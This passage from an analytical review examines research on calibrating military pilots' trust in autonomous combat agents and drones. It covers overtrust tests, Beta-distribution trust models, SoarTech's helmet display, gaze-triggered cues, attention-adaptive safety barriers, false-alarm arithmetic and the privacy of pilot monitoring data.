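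The test can also flag overtrust when the pilot has instead misjudged their own ability. For example, a pilot might correctly estimate the agent's chance of success at 0.55 but put their own at 0.50 when it is 0.70. They rely on the agent, and the test flags overtrust even though their trust in the agent is accurate. They need more confidence in themselves, which a message that the agent is unreliable would not give them. The version of the test in Taylor's SoarTech presentation uses the same symbol for real and perceived ability, so it does not separate the two.

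A fighter pilot who takes over the flying has less attention for the wider battle, so the agent should sometimes fly even when the pilot is better at it. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man, the pilot's ability, by a coefficient that reflects how much the person wants to do the task by hand. With a coefficient of 0.7, an ability of 0.70 counts as 0.49, which is below the agent's 0.55 in the first example, so the flag disappears. The right coefficient would change whenever a new threat appeared, and the aircraft would have to update it each time.

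### What happened when people got a warning

Okamura and Yamada tried the test online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either left the inspection to the drone or examined a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50 percent. A gauge on the screen showed its reliability throughout.

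Four groups received a cue if they chose the drone in the storm and had also done so at one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or a written message that the choice might not be a good idea. A fifth group received no cue. Of the 194 participants, 116 completed enough checkpoints for the analysis.

People without a cue hardly reacted to the storm or the gauge. They inspected 15 percent of the checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22 percent in bad weather, which was not a significant change. The share rose from 17 to 63 percent in the group with the written message, and to between 37 and 42 percent in the other three groups with cues.

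Accuracy in bad weather was 72 percent with the written message and 60 percent without any cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. The gain is nevertheless about what the change in choices should produce. Manual inspections in bad weather were right about 86 percent of the time, so the expected accuracy is

0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50 = 0.73 with the message, and

0.22 × 0.86 + 0.78 × 0.50 = 0.58 without a cue.

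The experiment was probably too small to confirm the improvement, since this comparison included only six inspections per person. However, the group with the message was significantly better than the group without cues at telling roads with potholes from roads without them.

The system was given the drone's true reliability, which the experimenters had set themselves, but no aircraft will have that information. The test is also slow. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) criticises it for detecting misplaced trust only after a series of decisions, too late to prevent it. Participants in the drone task made a new choice at every checkpoint, whereas a fighter pilot may switch the agent on once and leave it on for the whole engagement, and a bad dive may leave no chance to choose again.

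### Keeping an estimate of trust up to date

To act sooner, the aircraft would need an estimate of trust that changes with each event. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, calculate one from the automation's record of successes and failures. Their model describes trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The estimate of trust is the mean of the curve:

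trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds another weight to β. In one illustration, Guo and Yang use a weight of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, because a failure usually affects trust more. If a pilot starts with α = 100 and β = 50, a short run looks like this:

| Event | α | β | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Success | 120 | 50 | 0.71 |
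| Success | 140 | 50 | 0.74 |
| Failure | 140 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Success | 160 | 100 | 0.62 |

The failure cancels more than the two successes had added, and it would take seven successes in a row to bring the estimate back to 0.74. As α and β grow, each new event matters less, so the estimate settles down. With these weights and an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, it settles at

(0.9 × 20) / (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50) = 0.78.

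Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. They fitted the model's starting values and weights to each new person using the other 38 people's data, the person's first ten ratings and one rating in every ten after that. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one rating in every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. The model was less accurate for people whose trust swung widely.

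It also assumes that the automation is always equally reliable and that everyone knows immediately whether it has succeeded. Neither assumption holds in a dogfight. An agent may become less reliable when it enters cloud, and a turn that looks like a mistake may give it an advantage 20 seconds later.

A failure that the pilot does not notice causes a worse problem. The model lowers its estimate of trust after every recorded failure, but a pilot who missed the failure trusts the agent as much as before. The estimate would then be too low, and the aircraft would fail to detect overtrust. Such cases could be common, given that only 34 percent of the people in Sibley and colleagues' experiment noticed when nearly perfect automation missed a target.

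The pilot's behaviour can help to correct the estimate. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, treat trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. They infer it from past outcomes and from whether the person follows each recommendation. Suppose the outcomes so far give a 60 percent chance that trust is high. Suppose also that people reject 10 percent of recommendations when their trust is high and 60 percent when it is low. If the person rejects the next one, the chance that their trust was high falls to

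(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.20.

Akash and colleagues based their model on a simulated search of buildings that might contain gunmen. A robot advised participants whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took about three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost 20 seconds. The software used its estimates of trust and workload to decide how much of the robot's evidence to display with the advice. More evidence can raise trust but takes longer to read. Akash and colleagues report that adjusting the display this way can improve the joint performance of person and robot.

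The model is simplified so that trust affects only whether people follow advice, and workload affects only how quickly they respond. But Army aviators followed prompts more often when they were busy, so the model could misclassify an overloaded pilot as a trusting one.

### SoarTech's helmet display

SoarTech's group in DARPA's ACE programme worked on showing pilots how far they could trust a dogfighting agent at that moment. Taylor describes a display built in virtual reality that imitates a fighter pilot's helmet display, so the information stays in view when the pilot turns their head. The designers interviewed pilots, who wanted to know about safety, performance and the tactical situation, and whether each was getting better or worse.

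The display added three items to the usual speed, altitude and heading. A small scale showed whether the agent classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way the fight was moving. A number gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds ("W30: 75" meant 75 percent). A symbol showed the direction and strength of the agent's next manoeuvre, and a voice warned the pilot if the manoeuvre would exceed a set g-force. A coloured ring showed whether the agent or the pilot was flying.

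In November 2021, Halldale quoted Lauren Reinerman-Jones, a senior scientist at SoarTech, as calling the company's methods and models "operationally ready". Taylor's account seven months later was more modest. Pilots found the tactical scale useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The manoeuvre warning did not fully work during the evaluation, but the designers expected it to be more useful in real flight, where an unexpected turn presses the pilot into the seat.

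The greatest difficulty was the chance of winning, which Taylor reports was hard to compute and useful only if it was reliable. The plan was for software separate from the agent to estimate it from the agent's record in similar situations. Taylor concluded that the software would probably have to combine this outside estimate with the agent's assessment of itself. Agents from different developers did not supply equivalent data, and their assessments changed too quickly for a person to read, so the display had to slow them down.

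A rough calculation shows why the record alone may be too thin. To estimate a 75 percent chance of winning to within 5 points either way, with 95 percent confidence, testers need about

1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 288 fights.

That covers one kind of situation. If they distinguish three distances, three relative positions and three speeds, there are 27 kinds, which require nearly 7,800 fights in total. It is practical to simulate that many, but the agent may do worse in the air than in simulation.

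Even with a correct figure for the agent's chance of winning, the pilot would not know whether to take over. If the display shows 40 percent because the adversary has the better position, a pilot might conclude that the agent is failing, even if their own chance in the same position is only 20 percent. Okamura and Yamada's test requires both numbers, and the display showed only the agent's. Estimating the pilot's chance would require a similar record of that pilot's fights, which would be much harder to collect.

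An overall score for the agent is easier to obtain, but it can mislead. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot system that compares a user's estimated trust with the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness and intervenes when the gap is too large. They tried it in fifteen sessions on hiring, finance and legal tasks. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task at hand, which they identify as a flaw. An observer supplied the evidence by hand during the sessions, which nobody could do for an aircraft in combat.

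Ding and colleagues also point out that such a system never sees trust or trustworthiness directly, so it can be no better than its two estimates. When it subtracts one from the other, their errors combine. The best-documented of the physiological models, by Rindfuss and colleagues, had a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate of the agent's reliability is off by 0.10, and the two errors are independent, the typical error of the gap is

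√(0.13² + 0.10²) = 0.16.

The gaps in the two intercept examples, 0.25 and 0.15, are then hard to tell from noise in a single reading. The calculation also assumes that trust ratings and success rates share a scale, which they do not.

### Raising trust is not the same as calibrating it

A display can make pilots trust an agent more without helping them trust it at the right times. Suppose pilots rate their trust at 4.0 out of 5 when the agent flies well and 3.5 when it flies badly. One new display changes these ratings to 4.5 and 4.4, which raises average trust but leaves pilots hardly able to tell good flying from bad. Another changes them to 4.1 and 2.4. This display is far more useful, even though it lowers average trust, because pilots trust the agent much less when it flies badly.

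Researchers can tell which kind of display they have only if they measure the system's performance independently of users' opinions, as *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out. The two most relevant studies with military pilots both reported higher trust, but neither established that trust was better calibrated.

Smith and Schnell's experiment in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* came closest to combat. Pilots did tasks related to the fight during real manoeuvres, with and without the system for guiding their attention. With the system on, they reported more trust, did the tasks better and had a lower workload.

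The rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. The abstract gives the direction of each change but not its size, and it does not compare trust during good flying with trust during bad flying. As in the early L-29 flights, the agents' control was simulated, so the pilots may have had less at stake.

In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, 24 Army aviators each completed four ten-minute sessions, with or without the extra panel and with software that either prompted them before taking over a task or took it over automatically. The researchers had calculated the workload for all 192 combinations of tasks in advance, so the software could estimate an aviator's workload from what was on the screen rather than from noisy bodily signals.

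Aviators were better at answering questions about what was going on, such as which tasks the software had recently automated, when the software asked before taking over a task. They scored 0.85 without the panel and 0.82 with it, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when the software took tasks without asking. Asking first also had the benefit of cutting the share of time they spent looking at the automated fuel task, from 18 to 12 percent without the panel and from 33 to 14 percent with it.

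Vogl and colleagues interpret the reduced monitoring as better calibrated trust. But they kept the quality of the automation the same in every session, with a target score of 80 percent for three tasks and 85 percent for the fourth. Calibrated trust would rise and fall with that quality, so their experiment can't test calibration. The reduced monitoring might be efficient, or it might be the start of overtrust.

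Their advice about the panel has weaker support. They recommend hiding it during demanding phases of flight because it raised workload, and the strongest evidence for this is a measure of how efficiently aviators managed their tasks. They reversed the scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. In their table, the averages are −0.62 and −0.64 without the panel and −0.76 and −0.83 with it, so workload was lower with the panel. The text also says that aviators were better at predicting what would happen next without the panel, but the table gives average scores of 0.21 and 0.36 without it and 0.72 and 0.54 with it. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so this evidence does not justify removing explanations from a cockpit.

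### Responding to attention instead

An aircraft can avoid some of these difficulties by responding to what the pilot has or hasn't looked at, without trying to infer trust. If a pilot hasn't seen a warning that a sensor has failed, it makes sense for the aircraft to draw attention to the warning, whether the pilot trusts the agent too much or is busy.

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this idea with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student commanded three simulated drone operators who were protecting a convoy, while an eye tracker monitored where the student looked on the main map display. The display showed a message, a change of colour or a flashing box only if the student did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds.

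The students did better with the cues on a score that combined the convoy's survival, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes (p = .013). The improvement appeared only among those who did the session without cues first (p < .001). Those who started with the cues did about equally well in both sessions (p = .770).

Practice could explain this difference even if the cues helped. For example, if the cues add 10 points and practice adds 10 points to the second session, students who have the cues second would improve by 20 points. Students who have the cues first would lose 10 points without the cues but gain 10 from practice, so their score would stay the same. If the cues had no effect, these students should have improved in the session without them. The results are therefore consistent with a real benefit from the cues, provided that practice helped both groups equally.

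It is harder to explain how the cues worked, because 88 percent of the students did not notice them. Jei and colleagues suggest that information can influence people's decisions without their being aware of it. The cues did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption, and the experiment did not measure trust.

A different approach is to change how the aircraft flies. Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, studied a simulated surveillance aircraft that an autonomous pilot flew while a person on board identified ships. Some ships could damage the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons. To keep it out of these zones, the researchers used a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the aircraft may approach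 a boundary. In its simplest form, with distance as the safety margin, the rule is

closing speed ≤ α × distance to the zone.

With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from a zone may approach it at up to 100 metres per second, and one 500 metres away at up to 50. Doubling α doubles the permitted speed. In the adaptive version, α rose while the operator looked at the mission display and fell when they looked elsewhere, so the aircraft approached zones more cautiously when it had less supervision.

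Twenty-one people, five of them with pilot's licences, tried three versions. Missions averaged 229 seconds without a barrier, 367 with a fixed barrier and 241 with the adaptive one. Both barriers prevented almost all damage. The remaining damage occurred when operators suddenly changed the destination while the aircraft was flying at full speed at the edge of a zone.

Jimenez Cortes and colleagues attribute the time saved to adapting the barrier to the operator's attention. However, they set the fixed barrier at the most cautious level the adaptive one could reach. A fixed barrier with a higher α might have been just as fast and safe, without an eye tracker. They would need to test such a barrier to show that the gaze data made a difference.

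The design still has an advantage for combat aircraft, because misreading the pilot's attention only makes the aircraft fly more cautiously for a while, or less cautiously within a limit that designers can set. Ding and colleagues provide slight support for changing what the software does. Their system was supposed to respond to overtrust with explanations, but correcting the chatbot's output narrowed the gap in all six cases they observed. In a dogfight, though, caution can be dangerous, since an agent that turns less sharply whenever the pilot looks away may lose.

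### Most alarms may be false

Suppose a pilot's trust is misplaced 10 percent of the time, and a detector gives the right answer 80 percent of the time whether trust is misplaced or not. That would be good going, considering how gaze and bodily classifiers have done in much easier conditions. If the detector checks the pilot once a minute for 100 minutes, trust is misplaced in 10 of them and the detector catches 8. In the other 90 minutes, it raises 18 false alarms. The share of alarms that are false is

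18 / (18 + 8) = 0.69.

The pilot would receive an alarm about every four minutes, and about 69 percent of the alarms would be wrong. Many pilots would soon ignore even the correct ones. Pilots who obeyed the alarms might be worse off, because a false warning of overtrust encourages a pilot to take over from an agent that is performing well.

Requiring two alarms in a row would help, much as Okamura and Yamada waited for a second doubtful choice. If the detector's errors were independent from one check to the next and the pilot's state did not change, the false share would fall to

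(0.9 × 0.2²) / (0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8²) = 0.36.

The detector would then catch only 64 percent of the cases and take twice as long. In practice the gain would be smaller because errors tend to repeat. For example, a pilot who constantly scans the instruments out of habit will look distrustful at every check.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to make the detector much better at recognising well-placed trust. To catch 80 percent of cases of misplaced trust and have only one in five alarms be false, it would have to correctly identify about 98 percent of cases of well-placed trust.

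Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak sign of overtrust might justify making a sensor warning slightly brighter, which does little harm if the sign is wrong. A spoken warning or a change to the agent's tactics should require stronger evidence. For undertrust, the aircraft could wait for a quiet moment to explain a manoeuvre, because monitoring too closely rarely puts the pilot in immediate danger.

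### Distraction and being watched

Any attempt to correct a pilot's trust takes some attention away from the mission. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, researchers are interested in showing such information selectively partly because monitoring it constantly can increase workload. Taylor warns that a display can even reduce trust in an agent that is performing well. A helmet display has little room, and a number that flickers between 60 and 75 percent may draw the pilot's eye away from the adversary. A selective cue takes less attention overall, but it appears when something has changed, which is often when the pilot is busiest.

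Pilots may also change where they look once they know how the system responds to their gaze, and gaze would then no longer be a good sign of attention. If the system issues a warning whenever they haven't checked the agent for 20 seconds, they can prevent it by glancing at the right display without reading it. With an adaptive barrier like the one that Jimenez Cortes and colleagues tested, an operator in a hurry could stare at the mission display to make the aircraft fly faster.

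The gaze experiments could not detect whether people were looking at displays only to satisfy the system. Jei and colleagues did not tell students which session had the cues, and Jimenez Cortes and colleagues did not show which barrier was active, to avoid influencing people's strategies. This made the comparison cleaner, but squadron pilots would learn the rules within a few flights. Researchers could explain the rules to half of the participants and then plant faults in the agent's flying. If the informed group looked at the right displays as often as the others but caught fewer faults, their glances would have become a habit for satisfying the system.

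Pilots' behaviour will also depend on who sees the data. Engineers could use a record of gaze, heart rate and estimated trust to improve the agent, but instructors, commanders and accident investigators could also be interested in it. Flight surgeons, who decide whether pilots are medically fit to fly, might find signs of illness in it. A pilot who expects a poor evaluation for "undertrust" has a reason to leave the agent in control despite real doubts. The monitoring would then encourage the reliance it was supposed to check, and the pilot would seem from the log to trust the agent.

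An air force could reduce this pressure by processing the signals on the aircraft and erasing them after landing, but engineers could not then find out which alarms had been false. It could instead keep the records without names, but in a test with nine pilots, the date and the aircraft may be enough to identify someone. A rule against using trust data in evaluations and medical decisions would keep the data more useful for research, if pilots believed that their commanders would follow it.
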